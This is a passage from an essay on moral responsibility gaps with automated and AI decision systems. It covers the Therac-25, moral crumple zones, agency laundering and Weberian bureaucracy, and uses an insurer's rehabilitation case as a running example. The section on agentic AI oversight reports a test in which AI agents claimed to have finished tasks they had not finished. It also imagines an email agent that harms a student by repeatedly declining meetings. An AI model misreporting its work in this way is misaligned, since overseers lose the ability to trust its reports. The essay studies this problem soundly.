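The philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven had reached a similar conclusion in 1998 about people who use expert systems, so his argument does not depend on the system being able to learn. Rooksby (2009) sets out the argument and replies to it in *How to be a responsible slave*. Van den Hoven calls some users "epistemically enslaved", meaning that they depend on a system for their knowledge and have no room to judge for themselves. Such a user has good reason to trust the system but cannot assess its output. She cannot follow what the computers are doing, the system may contain errors, and she has to decide quickly without outside advice. She also cannot question the system as she would a human expert.

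She therefore cannot check the system, and she cannot responsibly ignore it, because it is usually more reliable than she is. Van den Hoven infers that she cannot think for herself about the right thing to do or fully justify her action to others, and that she is therefore not morally responsible for a disaster she helps to cause. An insurance reviewer who confirms four hundred decisions a day fits much of this description.

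Rooksby objects that the argument would excuse too many people. Everyone relies on mechanics and builders whose work they cannot assess, and nobody thinks this dependence removes their moral responsibility. Apart from the time pressure, van den Hoven's conditions describe much of ordinary life.

Her more important objection is that these users keep more independence than he recognises. An air traffic controller may see an aircraft heading for a runway that the computer lists as clear. She can believe her eyes and still act on the computer's information, because she knows it is right more often than she is. If this ends in disaster, the controller can argue that deferring to the computer was reasonable, but not that it forced her to believe anything. The distinction matters in practice because others can examine whether her decision was reasonable.

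Users may also have a choice about how to act on information they cannot check. French police officers shot and killed the driver of a car that a computer had wrongly reported as stolen. Even if they had to believe the report, it contained no instruction to shoot, and Rooksby holds that they can be answerable for how they acted on it. She accepts that someone who takes orders from a system may have no reasonable alternative. The insurance reviewer has a choice, as the officers did, if her screen shows the physiotherapist's note about the stairs and lets her extend the stay. But if it shows only a number and a "confirm" button, Rooksby's objection gives little reason to hold her responsible.

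Van den Hoven does not fully excuse such users. He thinks that anyone with a task must also make sure they can do it without causing harm, which he calls a "meta-task responsibility". On this view, the reviewer should have protested about her workload before anyone came to harm. Rooksby thinks this asks too much of a junior employee, who cannot find faults in the software or investigate whether her superiors entered false information. She places the duty first on the group, which should give its staff time, training and a safe way to report problems. She admits that this may leave nobody obvious to answer for a disaster, but calls that "a different sort of problem". For the patient, though, the problem is much the same, because nobody may check the working conditions until the group decides who should.

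### Four gaps instead of one

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias described only one of four responsibility gaps, the one concerning culpability, or deserving blame. The other three can arise even when nobody is looking for someone to blame.

| Gap | What goes wrong | Example from Santoni de Sio and Mecacci | The rehabilitation case |
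|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Everyone involved has a legitimate excuse | A partly automated car crashes in a way that no individual could predict or prevent | A learned system ends the stay too early through an error that nobody could foresee |
| Moral accountability | People cannot explain their own decisions to others | A doctor cannot give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis | The reviewer cannot tell the patient why the system chose 14 days |
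| Public accountability | Public bodies cannot explain their decisions to a public forum | A government relies on a private company's system | If the insurer is a public body, its contractor refuses to explain the system to parliament |
| Active responsibility | People do not see their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it | Engineers and managers consider only the technical benefits | The manager considers only the savings |

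Active responsibility is the closest of the four to a commitment to a result, because it concerns what people do before anything goes wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a manager at a technology company who sincerely believes that her product benefits the public and that reducing its possible harms is not her job. She lacks the kind of excuse Matthias discusses, because nothing about the machine prevents her from thinking about its effects.

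Learning is only one source of these gaps. Companies often keep their systems secret even when their own engineers understand them. In public administration, much of the discretion once held by officials who met citizens in person has passed to programmers and data analysts whose work few outsiders see. Virginia Eubanks, who studied welfare systems in the United States, describes private contractors that could not or would not explain their systems' failures. So even a program that only applies written rules can leave a claimant without an explanation, though someone could in principle read the rules.

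Closing one gap can leave another open. Suppose the insurer uses a learned system with a tool that shows which facts most influenced each estimate. The patient goes home on day 14 and falls on the stairs. When she complains, the reviewer can tell her that the system gave great weight to how well her wound had healed and had no information about where she lived. The reviewer can account for the decision, but it may still be unfair to blame anyone for it. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out, people may be able to understand a complex system after an accident without having been able to predict its behavior. The manager could also read the explanation and still think only about costs.

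Paying the patient without asking about fault would not close any of these gaps, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that a rich company may barely notice such payments. They propose "meaningful human control", which means, among other things, arranging the work so that for each relevant action of a system, at least one person understands what the system can do, recognises their responsibility for what it does, and can act on that responsibility. If an insurer can arrange this, its own choices are partly responsible for a gap that seems to result from the technology.

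### Choosing to use an unpredictable system

Several critics think people can be held responsible for choosing to put these machines into service. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a military commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable system that goes on to kill civilians, and a manager at a car company who allows a vehicle onto public roads although she knows that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. Both can deserve blame. This reply accepts that blame requires knowledge and control, but denies that everyone who uses a learning machine lacks them. The manager knows that the car is unpredictable and controls whether it is on the road, so she can be blamed even if she does not know what it will do on a given afternoon. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are less sure about developers, who often have little say in such decisions.

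Schulzke raises a similar objection to Sparrow's claim about commanders. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, he argues that the military chain of command makes it possible to determine who is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, and so rejects the premise that everyone around the machine escapes responsibility.

The reply works well against careless users. If the insurer's manager knows that her system sends 3 percent of patients home too early, she cannot claim to be surprised when one of them falls. She knew this would happen to some patients, though not which ones, and if she made no provision for people who live alone, it seems fair to blame her. But suppose that clinicians working without the system had sent 8 percent home too early, that the manager tested the system thoroughly and had someone examine doubtful cases, and that the patient fell because of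 an error no test had revealed. The manager can then explain her choice, which was a good one, and blaming her for the fall would be unfair in the way that Matthias describes.

So the gap seems to be real but much smaller than the argument first suggests. It covers harm from careful and well-justified use, and much actual use is neither. Matthias partly allowed for this when he wrote that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without proper warnings. In a 2023 interview with The Irish Times, he said that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". But people who ignore a rule in this way usually know about it and could have followed it. It would be fair to blame them, and the problem is that nobody holds them to account.

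Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that the gap exists but deny that it matters morally. Bridges and buildings sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that no one is to blame. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for learning machines if the makers have reduced the risk, both to each person and overall, as far as technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in culpability are acceptable, but object that this standard lets engineers decide which ones. They point out that courts in medical negligence cases have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions, which can be unreasonable or serve the profession's own interests. The patient could raise the same objection if the only people who thought 3 percent acceptable were those who built the system and those who saved money by using it.

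### Owing repair without being at fault

Goetze accepts that there may be nobody to blame, but denies that this leaves everyone involved with no further responsibility. Suppose a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents didn't do it, but people expect them to apologise, make sure the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, they would seem not to understand what being a parent involves. Goetze also uses Bernard Williams's example of a careful lorry driver who runs over a child. The driver is not at fault, but something would be wrong with him if he felt no more regret than a bystander.

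Goetze explains such cases by "moral entanglement", a relationship in which it is unclear where one's own agency ends and another's behaviour begins. Parents raise a child, for example, but nobody can say exactly how much of the child's behaviour comes from them. Developers are similarly connected to a learned system because they choose the training data and the measure of success and decide when training is complete. If the system harms someone, the developers should take on some of the duties of a person at fault, such as apologising, explaining what happened and putting it right. Goetze discusses an automated loan decision in the Blog of the APA and extends these duties to the bank employees who use and maintain the system, arguing that they should replace it if they cannot explain how it decides.

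Legal liability and professional codes could also make someone respond to the harm. Goetze thinks they don't explain why it should be that person in particular, so developers may feel the burden is arbitrary. Entanglement offers a reason that people already accept in family life.

Goetze's comparison with parents is less convincing as a measure of how much someone owes. Entanglement is stronger when the connection is more central to a person's identity, so parents owe more for their children than citizens owe for their state. This seems to imply that a programmer who sees her work as just a job owes the patient less than a colleague who identifies strongly with it, even though they wrote the same software. Goetze also gives a better reason, which is that computing professionals are often best placed to foresee the harm and correct the system. But the person best placed to help this patient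 is whoever can reopen her case, and that is probably not a programmer.

### Responsibility through delegation

Other philosophers focus on the people who handed the decision over. Zoë Porter, the lead author of *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, developed such an account in her doctoral thesis, *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (2021), and credits Ezio Di Nucci with much of the idea. She imagines a well-run care home where a robot helps residents to stand up and adapts to their preferences. A resident called Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. For no discernible reason, the combination makes the robot pull too hard, and it wrenches his shoulders and wrists. The home had chosen the robot carefully, and nobody foresaw the accident.

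Porter holds that the people who delegated the task are responsible for Tom's injury, including those who put the robot to work in the home and those who designed and approved it for that purpose. She rejects the premise that responsibility always requires knowing about and controlling the harmful action, because she considers the earlier decision to delegate enough. Whether these people also deserve blame is a separate question. They do if they were negligent, if they left moral values out of their risk assessment, or if the robot's purpose did not justify exposing residents to the risk. Porter could therefore agree with Matthias that sometimes nobody deserves blame, but she would not accept that nobody is responsible.

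AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps on their own, make it harder for people to keep control of what they delegate. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes the head of a research group who lets an agent manage her correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts replies and declines meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. She would save no time if she approved each step, but if she only looked at occasional summaries, she could miss harm that builds up slowly. For example, the agent might decline a student's meeting requests so often that the student is left without supervision, although each refusal looked reasonable.

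Baum and colleagues propose that the head of the group should state in advance what the agent is for, which considerations it must respect and when it must ask her. She should then inspect what it did and revise her instructions. If the student complains, the head should be judged on whether her instructions and inspections were adequate for someone with a duty to supervise students, regardless of whether she foresaw the particular refusal. She owes the student an answer even if she was not at fault, which they call "strict moral answerability". She might justify what happened, or admit that it was wrong and offer an excuse. If she can do neither, she may deserve blame. The student is entitled to an answer even if nobody can reconstruct what the agent took into account.

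Baum and colleagues say this closes the responsibility gap, which is true if the gap concerns who must answer. But they accept that a good excuse can make blame unfair, so the smaller gap in blame remains. Their proposal also depends on people being able to find out what the agent did, and they cite a test by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished. They think people should postpone using a high-risk agent if they cannot properly oversee it, a view close to Sparrow's position on weapons.

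Their example is fairly easy because one person gives the agent its instructions, reads its records and knows the student. At an insurer, one department might buy the agent, another write its instructions and a third inspect its records. Baum and colleagues expect such arrangements to make many people responsible rather than nobody. The patient with the broken hip might then be entitled to an answer from all three departments, but each could refer her to the other two.

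## The view that organisations disperse responsibility that people still have

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computers were making it easier for responsible people to avoid answering for harm. She thought such people usually exist, but that the way organisations build, sell and describe their systems hides them, so victims blame bad luck. In Matthias's responsibility gap, by contrast, nobody is responsible. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), Nissenbaum, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues write that the barriers to accountability come from how companies produce software and how institutions adopt it, and are not necessarily inherent in software, so people could change them.

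### The Therac-25

Nissenbaum's own example was the Therac-25, a Canadian machine that treated cancer with electrons or X-rays. Patients could normally expect something like a mild sunburn, according to the Online Ethics Center's *Therac-25 Case Narrative*. By June 1985, a clinic in Marietta, Georgia, had successfully given 20,000 treatments with its machine, according to Rose's *Fatal Dose* (1994). That month, the machine gave Katie Yarborough a massive overdose during her twelfth treatment. This was the first of six known accidents, some of them fatal.

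In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes how a radiation overdose could happen. A technician quickly typed an incorrect series of commands. The machine released radiation but displayed an error as if it had not, so the technician gave the patient another dose.

Leveson and Turner (1993) explain in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that the computers in two older models, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, only added convenience to hardware that could work safely without them. But the Therac-25 relied on software for nearly all of its safety. Even so, its first safety analysis left the software out, according to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, and when patients were hurt, the investigators at first examined only the hardware.

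### Four barriers to accountability

Nissenbaum followed the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who held that a person is to blame for a harm if their faulty action caused it. She called people accountable when they step forward to answer for such a harm. Each of her four barriers interferes with a different part of this process.

When harm involves "many hands", it is hard to tell who caused it. A programmer wrote the Therac-25's code, other people decided to do without independent hardware protection, and someone else left the software out of the safety analysis. Hospitals and regulators contributed too. Computing Cases' *Therac-25* points out that an operator cannot see a patient in trouble if someone has unplugged the treatment room camera, and that unreported accidents help to cause later ones. Each of these people could say that their part would have done no harm without the others, but some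 of them still had duties of their own. Computing Cases holds that the programmer should have told his superiors about the danger of relying on software alone, although it is unclear whether he saw the danger, since few people understood software safety at the time.

Calling errors "bugs" makes it hard to tell whether anyone was at fault. Programmers often describe bugs as inevitable in any large program, and when everyone expects some errors, people are less likely to ask whether careless work caused a particular one. BTW Media, a trade publication, reports that the older Therac-20 had a related defect but caused no comparable harm, because independent circuits stopped the beam. Perhaps no programmer could have avoided every bug in the Therac-25, but someone still chose a design in which a bug could harm a patient.

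People can also blame the computer itself. In June 1986 a New York Times headline attributed the overdoses to a "Computer Mistake", and the article began by saying that a malfunction had apparently caused them. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting. The bullet is part of the cause, but it has no intentions and cannot be held accountable. Readers given such an explanation tend to underestimate the part that people played. The headline rightly did not blame the technicians, who had no way of knowing about the fault, but it gave readers no reason to ask who had designed the machine.

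Nissenbaum's fourth barrier, "ownership without liability", can protect a company even when everyone knows who made the mistake. Software companies claimed strong property rights over their programs while denying liability for defects. They printed the denial in a licence inside the box, and customers accepted it by opening the wrapping. The Therac-25 is a weaker example because its manufacturer faced many lawsuits. A better example would be a hospital that bought an ordinary dose-calculation program, found that it multiplied two numbers wrongly, and then read in the licence that the seller promised nothing about its results.

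### Answering and paying

Nissenbaum wanted the computing profession to adopt an explicit standard of care, meaning an agreed description of what competent developers do to make software safe. Investigators could then tell which errors resulted from poor work and which occurred despite good work. Cooper and colleagues point out that, as tools for finding errors improve, a bug once considered "inevitable" can become evidence of negligence.

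She also favoured strict liability for producers, because the company best placed to prevent the harm has a reason to be careful if it must pay without proof of fault, even when no outsider can trace the mistake to a person. But she insisted on keeping compensation separate from accountability. Compensation depends on the victim's loss and is complete once somebody has paid. If a court divides the payment equally between the manufacturer and a hospital, each pays less because of the other. Accountability depends on what each person did, so the analyst who left out the software has just as much to explain if the programmer also made a mistake.

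Strict liability may not worry a rich company, and standards can backfire. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner warn that overly strict standards can require outdated techniques and shift responsibility from the manufacturer to the government. A company could then answer every complaint by saying that it had met the official standard. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, the US Food and Drug Administration changed its reporting requirements for radiation equipment after the accidents. Better reporting makes it harder for a manufacturer to claim that it did not know about a problem, although it does not put anyone on trial.

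### How the barriers apply to learned systems

Cooper and colleagues think all four barriers are higher for learned systems. One group chooses the data and decides what the program should learn to predict. Another chooses a type of model, trains many versions and keeps the one with the best score. Others monitor it in use. A bias in the data may grow when developers select the final version, so it can be hard to say which group caused it. Many developers also start from a pre-trained model that another company released for general use, itself the work of many people. Cooper and colleagues still think tracing the harm is a technical problem that people can solve.

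The excuse about bugs becomes more plausible with statistical prediction, where errors are normal. Developers distrust a model that is right 100 percent of the time, since it has probably memorised its examples. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94 percent accuracy. If it misses a patient's tumour, the developers can say that they expected some errors and that the system works as promised. If someone objects that a general figure does not excuse this particular failure, the developers can call it a bug. They can alternate between these replies indefinitely. With either reply, they leave out that people decided to accept six errors in every hundred and could have arranged for a dermatologist to look at the doubtful cases.

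A mathematical result can serve the same purpose. When reporters found racial bias in a tool that Northpointe sold to American courts for predicting reoffending, the company replied that mathematical definitions of fairness conflict with one another, and pointed to one by which its tool showed no bias. The definitions do conflict, but the company still chose one, and could have explained why it preferred that one to the others. Developers can blame chance in a similar way. Training the same model on the same images in a different order can noticeably change how well it detects tumours. Developers often put this down to randomness, although they could try several orders and report how much the results vary.

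Ownership causes further difficulties because companies refuse to show their systems to independent auditors, saying the systems contain trade secrets. Some companies also blame the user. Cooper and colleagues give the example of Tesla, whose "AutoPilot" has a name that might lead drivers to expect too much of it.

Today, the rehabilitation case would involve at least four parties. Suppose the insurer has replaced its 14-day rule with a product that reads each patient's file and recommends when to end payments. The vendor built the product on another company's language model. When the patient asks who is responsible for sending her home, she might get these answers.

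| Party | What it did | Whom it refers her to |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trained a general-purpose model and published little about the data | The vendor, because the licence requires vendors to test medical uses themselves |
| Vendor | Adapted the model to estimate how long patients need rehabilitation | The insurer, because the contract calls the estimates advice |
| Insurer | Bought the product and gave its reviewers two minutes per case | The reviewer, because she has the final decision |
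| Reviewer | Pressed "confirm" | The vendor, because she cannot see how the product reached its estimate |

All these answers may be accurate and still not help the patient. Cooper and colleagues suggest that many or all of the parties could in principle be accountable at once, and that auditors should examine each stage separately, without waiting for harm. The vendor would then have to show how often its estimates are wrong for people who live alone, and the insurer would have to defend the two minutes, regardless of anyone else's duties.

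It can also be unclear who is entitled to an explanation. If the product makes more errors for people who live alone, everyone in that group faces a higher risk, but only some of them fall. Cooper and colleagues think it can be hard to decide whether the company should answer to the whole group or only to those it harmed. It seems reasonable to answer to the whole group, since the patient needs to know what went wrong in her case and the others need to know that it could happen to them.

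Developers don't always use the excuses available to them. Cooper and colleagues note that many computer scientists traced unfair discrimination to biased data and tried to correct for it, when they could have dismissed the discrimination as a bug or an unavoidable property of machine learning. This is some evidence that the barriers to accountability depend on what a profession tolerates.

### Operators who take the blame

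The reviewer is the easiest person in the chain for the patient to find. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Similarly, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the technical system and the people who control it from further away.

One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and water drained out. Backup water could not reach the reactor because someone had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct reading of the water level in the reactor core. They concluded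 that there was too much water and turned off the remaining pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

Less than two weeks later, a Los Angeles Times headline blamed the accident primarily on human error, by which the press meant error by the operators. But managers had kept the reactor running despite knowing for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble, and they had told workers to save money by taking shortcuts when testing the valves. Designers had given the operators a misleading control room.

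Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. One of them pulled the nose up, which slowed the plane until it stalled, meaning the wings no longer held it in the air. He should have pushed the nose down. But whenever the plane tilted up far enough, the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning, which came back when a pilot began to correct the error. The controls also gave neither pilot any physical sign of what the other was doing. Airbus already knew these sensors could freeze and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this plane. American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

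In the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg, the software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber's system had switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking. The day after the crash, the local police chief said Uber would likely not be at fault and that she would not rule out charges against the safety driver.

Elish argues that these operators received much more of the blame than their share of control would justify, because the people who had designed and managed the systems were harder to see. She does not claim that the operators did nothing wrong. The pilots had enough time to recover, and the safety driver may have been watching a television programme. Three well-known accidents and a selection of headlines cannot show how often this happens. Elish and Hwang (2015) offer somewhat broader support in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, a history of autopilots and cruise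 control. They found that attention stayed on human responsibility even as machines did more of the work.

She also explains that the Therac-25 case was different because the accidents came to light slowly. Newspapers reported them about a year after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer. She expects moral crumple zones to form mainly in the days after a highly publicised accident, when reporters know little beyond who was at the controls. If so, an organisation could protect its staff to some extent by waiting for the investigation before naming anyone.

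An article on AIhub, a website about AI research, adds that operators also prevent failures all the time, for which the technology gets the credit. The insurance reviewer might notice that a patient cannot climb stairs and extend her stay. The insurer's figures would then show that very few patients are harmed under the new system. If the reviewer misses the next such patient, the same figures make the mistake look like hers.

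### Using a system to hide one's own part

An operator can become a crumple zone without anyone intending it. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, describe something closer to deception. Just as criminals mix illegal cash with the income of an honest business, people can mix their own decisions with those of an apparently neutral process. On their definition, someone launders her agency when five conditions hold:

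1. She is morally responsible for some area of activity.
2. She ensures that another person, process or thing plays a causal part in it.
3. She states or implies that this other party's part has morally relevant qualities, such as being neutral or reliable.
4. This obscures how much she herself caused.
5. As a result, she fails to account adequately for things in that area for which she is morally responsible.

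In their first example, which does not involve a computer, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject without angering the people who teach it. She has the authority to do it herself, but she appoints a committee of colleagues who she knows oppose the subject, and when the teachers complain, she says that the committee decided. Suppose another head of department also expects a committee to abolish the subject, but appoints one because she believes that departments should govern themselves. The outcome is the same, but she has not laundered anything, because she only has to account for letting the committee decide and can explain that honestly.

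Rubel and colleagues draw the same distinction within Uber's app for drivers. The app reminds drivers that they are close to an earnings goal, which may keep them working longer. Uber has openly said that this is the purpose, so the reminders are not a case of laundering. The app also shows drivers when to expect "surge" prices, as if Uber had no control over them. Uber's former chief executive said, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." But Uber designed the surge system and uses it to get drivers onto the road.

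Their treatment of Facebook is less convincing. In 2017 journalists found that Facebook's software would let them aim advertisements at people who had described themselves as "Jew haters", and that it suggested further categories to enlarge the audience. A Facebook executive replied that the company had never intended or anticipated such use. Rubel and colleagues count this as agency laundering even if Facebook was merely negligent. The company owed a better explanation, since it had chosen to save money by not having people check the categories. But the contrast between the two department heads depended on what each was trying to do. If negligence is enough, the term covers both a plan to avoid questions and a failure to think of them, which makes it less useful for telling the two apart.

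The insurer's manager would be laundering her agency if she trained a system on records from years when the company sent patients home early, knowing it would recommend about 14 days, and then told clinics that an independent clinical model had set the date. She would not be doing so if she adopted the system because she believed it matched patients' needs, said so, and explained which records it was trained on.

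### Complaints that cannot change anything

Dan Davies, a former Bank of England economist, introduced the term "accountability sink" in 2024 for an arrangement in which the person you complain to cannot change anything. For example, an airline passenger whose flight is cancelled may shout at a gate employee who did not cancel it and cannot offer a hotel room. The employee has no way to tell the managers who set the policy how it affects people, so the policy continues after the passenger gives up.

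An accountability sink does not need a machine, whereas Schmitz and Bryson's similar-sounding "ethics sink" depends on people treating a thing as a moral agent. *Beyond Accountability?* (Davies, 2025) begins by asking whether the slogan on the supposed IBM training slide is true. Davies's earlier idea of the accountability sink gives one reason for doubt, since an office full of people can be just as hard to hold to account if none of those who meet the public has any authority.

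This can work without anyone hiding anything. The insurer could print the manager's name on every letter and still send all calls to an employee who can only read out the rule. The manager also never learns that patients are going home unable to climb stairs, so when one of them falls, she can truthfully say that she did not know. But she did not know because of how the company handles complaints, and whoever designed that process, or keeps it after someone has pointed out this effect, has a weaker excuse.

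### Telling evasion from complexity

Large organisations divide work because no single person could do it all, and this disperses responsibility whether or not anyone wants it to. The insurer may separate its telephone staff from the people who set the rules simply because the jobs require different skills. Reinhart's *The many-hands and many-causes problems* distinguishes the difficulty of blaming anyone when many people contributed from the difficulty of finding a cause when many factors combined in a way nobody anticipated. A company with excellent records of who did what could still face the second difficulty. An article from the New England Board of Higher Education (NEBHE) warns that insisting on finding a culprit may hide faults in the system and unfairly single out one person, who would then be in the position of Elish's operators.

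Nissenbaum's view can accommodate much of this. Cooper and colleagues write that people may shift blame strategically or inadvertently, and Elish says that operators may become crumple zones by accident or by intention. But whether the arrangement was intended matters when deciding whether to blame someone for it, and several kinds of evidence bear on that intention.

If the division of labour is the only reason an organisation cannot assign blame, it should find it as difficult to assign credit. Suppose an insurer's process saves money but sends patients home too early. If the insurer pays a manager a bonus for the savings, then attributes the harm to a complex process with many participants, complexity is a poor explanation. It is also revealing when a company describes the same system differently before and after an accident. In 1986 a newspaper quoted an aviation expert who said that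 the computers in a new Airbus would protect the plane from "any dumb moves by the pilot". A manufacturer that sells a plane with such claims cannot easily argue after a crash that everything depended on the pilot.

Internal documents may show what people expected. An email in which the manager asks for a system that will "take the heat off us" would be evidence of laundering, while minutes in which her team debates how many patients the system might fail would be evidence against it. Investigators can also look at what happened after the first complaint. Complexity is a good explanation for an error that surprised everyone, but less so for the tenth identical error, especially if an inexpensive change would have prevented it.

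The decision to leave software out of the Therac-25's first safety analysis looks more like overconfidence than evasion, since many engineers of the time believed that software did not fail. The manufacturer's response to the first reports of overdoses is better evidence, because by then it had a reason to doubt that belief. At the insurer, someone could run the test deliberately by sending the manager a list of patients who went home unable to walk and a proposal to let the telephone staff reopen cases. If she agrees, the old arrangement was probably an oversight. If she refuses, she may have a good reason, such as cost or the risk of fraud, but she will have to state it, and the patient will know whom to ask.

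## The view that rules and institutions should answer instead of individuals

Some defenders of automated decisions think the demand for personal commitment is misplaced. An employee who cares about results may care more about some people than others, and the people who lose out may never find out why. On this view, a woman with a broken hip needs a published rule, an institution that tests it and a way to appeal, and the decision should not depend on whether a kind employee handles her case.

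### Rules "without regard for persons"

Winograd used Max Weber's account of bureaucracy to criticise expert systems, but Weber was also explaining why bureaucracy had replaced older ways of governing. In the chapter *Bureaucracy* of *Economy and Society*, Weber describes earlier officials who bought their posts or lived off the taxes they collected, and lords who acted from sympathy, favour and gratitude. A modern official draws a salary, keeps the office's money apart from his own and applies general rules "without regard for persons". Sager and Rosser (2021) explain in *Weberian Bureaucracy* that Weber's account is an "ideal type", a model that no real office fits exactly.

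Weber thought that a bureaucracy becomes more perfect as it removes love, hatred and other personal feelings from its business. This helped people who had no influential friends. They could learn the rule in advance, expect a reason for a decision and appeal to a higher office. The 14-day limit gives the patient some of this protection. She could have read it before she signed the contract, and if a clerk enters the wrong date she can prove the mistake. If each stay depended on one employee's judgement, an employee who disliked her accent could send her home on day 10 and claim that the decision was clinical.

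Weber also recognised that bureaucracy can make it harder to deal with a case in the way that best suits it. He added that formal equality does little for people without property, who want officials to even out their chances in life. The insurer's rule gives the same 14 days to a patient with a lift and a husband at home as to one who lives alone up two flights of stairs.

Weber also did not want to abolish personal responsibility. In *Politics as Vocation*, a lecture published in 1919, he said that a civil servant may object to an order, but if his superior insists, he should carry it out as conscientiously as if he agreed with it. The political leader, by contrast, bears "exclusive personal responsibility" for what he does and cannot pass it to anyone else. Weber complained that Germany had repeatedly put people with a civil servant's virtues into leading positions. His argument may therefore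 excuse the insurance reviewer who applies the rule, but not the directors. If the directors also say that they only follow the rules, the reviewer still obeys as Weber described, but no one takes the responsibility he assigned to the leader.

### Decisions that people can test and correct

An auditor can test software on as many cases as she likes, which was not possible with Weber's offices. To find out whether the insurer's system treats people who live alone differently, she can take 10,000 old files, change only the entry about who else lives in the home, and run both versions of each file. A human reviewer would get tired, recognise the duplicates and probably take more care while someone was watching. If the auditor finds a fault, a programmer may be able to correct it for every future patient at once. Retraining 200 reviewers would take much longer, and some would forget what they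 had been taught.

People are also less consistent than they think. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes an insurance company that asked its underwriters to set premiums for the same customers. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10 percent, but the typical difference was 55 percent. A fixed rule produces the same result from the same information every time, although a language model may not.

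Consistency has little value if the program is consistently worse than people. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues compared the two in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), using arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges had to decide whether a defendant would wait for trial in jail or at home, and by law they could consider only the risk that the defendant would not return to court. The researchers trained a program on some of the records to predict this risk, then simulated the results of letting it decide other cases. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done at home, so they estimated this, partly by comparing strict judges with lenient ones.

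They found in a simulation that the program could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7 percent while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people without any increase in missed dates. It could achieve such gains while reducing racial disparities among those in jail. The program ignored concerns that a judge may reasonably have, such as who will look after a defendant's children. Even so, the size of the gap suggests that many people went to jail because a human judge with full authority over the case misjudged the risk.

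Andy Masley draws a broader conclusion in his essay *It's much easier to hold computers accountable than it is to hold humans accountable*. He thinks people who share the supposed IBM slide mean that nobody can punish a computer. He argues that punishment is only a way to improve behaviour, and often a poor one. Engineers can monitor a computer constantly and rewrite it at the first sign of trouble, which would be monstrous to do to a person. When a Waymo self-driving car ran over a cat in San Francisco, people knew which company to complain to, and the company had a reason to improve its software. A human driver might have sped away before anyone could read the number plate. Masley also estimates that human drivers hit 75 to 150 times as many animals over the same distance, but he gives no source.

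He is right that a correction does more for the next victim than a punishment does, but someone has to notice the harm and want to prevent it. A dead cat and a car with the company's name on it attract attention. A patient who falls on her own stairs on day 20 may never appear in the insurer's records, which will show only that the system applied the rule correctly. Early discharges also save the insurer money, so it has less reason than Waymo to look for the problem. Software also spreads mistakes as quickly as corrections, so a bad rule can harm every hip patient the company insures, whereas a careless reviewer harms only the patients on her own list.

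Mowshowitz (1977), in *Computers and the Mechanization of Judgment*, warned that whoever decides what counts as evidence largely decides the conclusion. He mentions the sociologist Edward Peeples, who had collected anecdotal evidence that thousands of poor Americans relied on pet food for much of their diet. Peeples refused calls for a national survey because few people would admit something so humiliating. An audit that uses only the insurer's files has a similar weakness. The auditor could run all 10,000 files without learning that stairs matter, because no one had recorded the stairs.

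### Choices that have no right answer

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, John Danaher (2022) argues that people should sometimes welcome responsibility gaps, which most philosophers who write about them want to close. He bases his case for delegating some decisions to machines on how those decisions affect the people who make them.

Danaher calls a choice tragic when two obligations conflict and following one does not cancel the other. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it faces such a choice. Danaher explains this with a comparison from Bernard Williams. A man who believes he married on a Friday will drop the belief when he learns the date was a Saturday. But if he wants to spend the summer both in Aruba and at New York University, and chooses Aruba, he may still regret missing New York. The doctor's obligation to the second patient is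 more like the desire than the belief, because it remains after she has made the best decision she could.

People can cope with a hard choice by persuading themselves it was easy, which Danaher calls illusionism. They can also accept responsibility and live with the consequences. He thinks this can be admirable, but it exposes them to guilt and to blame from others who would have chosen differently. Or they can ask someone else to decide. For example, two farmers who can't agree on how to divide a field may go to an arbitrator to avoid making the decision themselves. But the burden then falls on another person. Facebook's content moderators look at disturbing material so that users don't have to, and many find the work traumatic.

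A machine can make the choice without suffering from it, at least with present technology. Danaher argues that people benefit fully only if they also accept a responsibility gap, which means they stop looking for someone to blame for how the machine resolved the conflict.

He sets several limits:

- The choice must be tragic, which many decisions are not.
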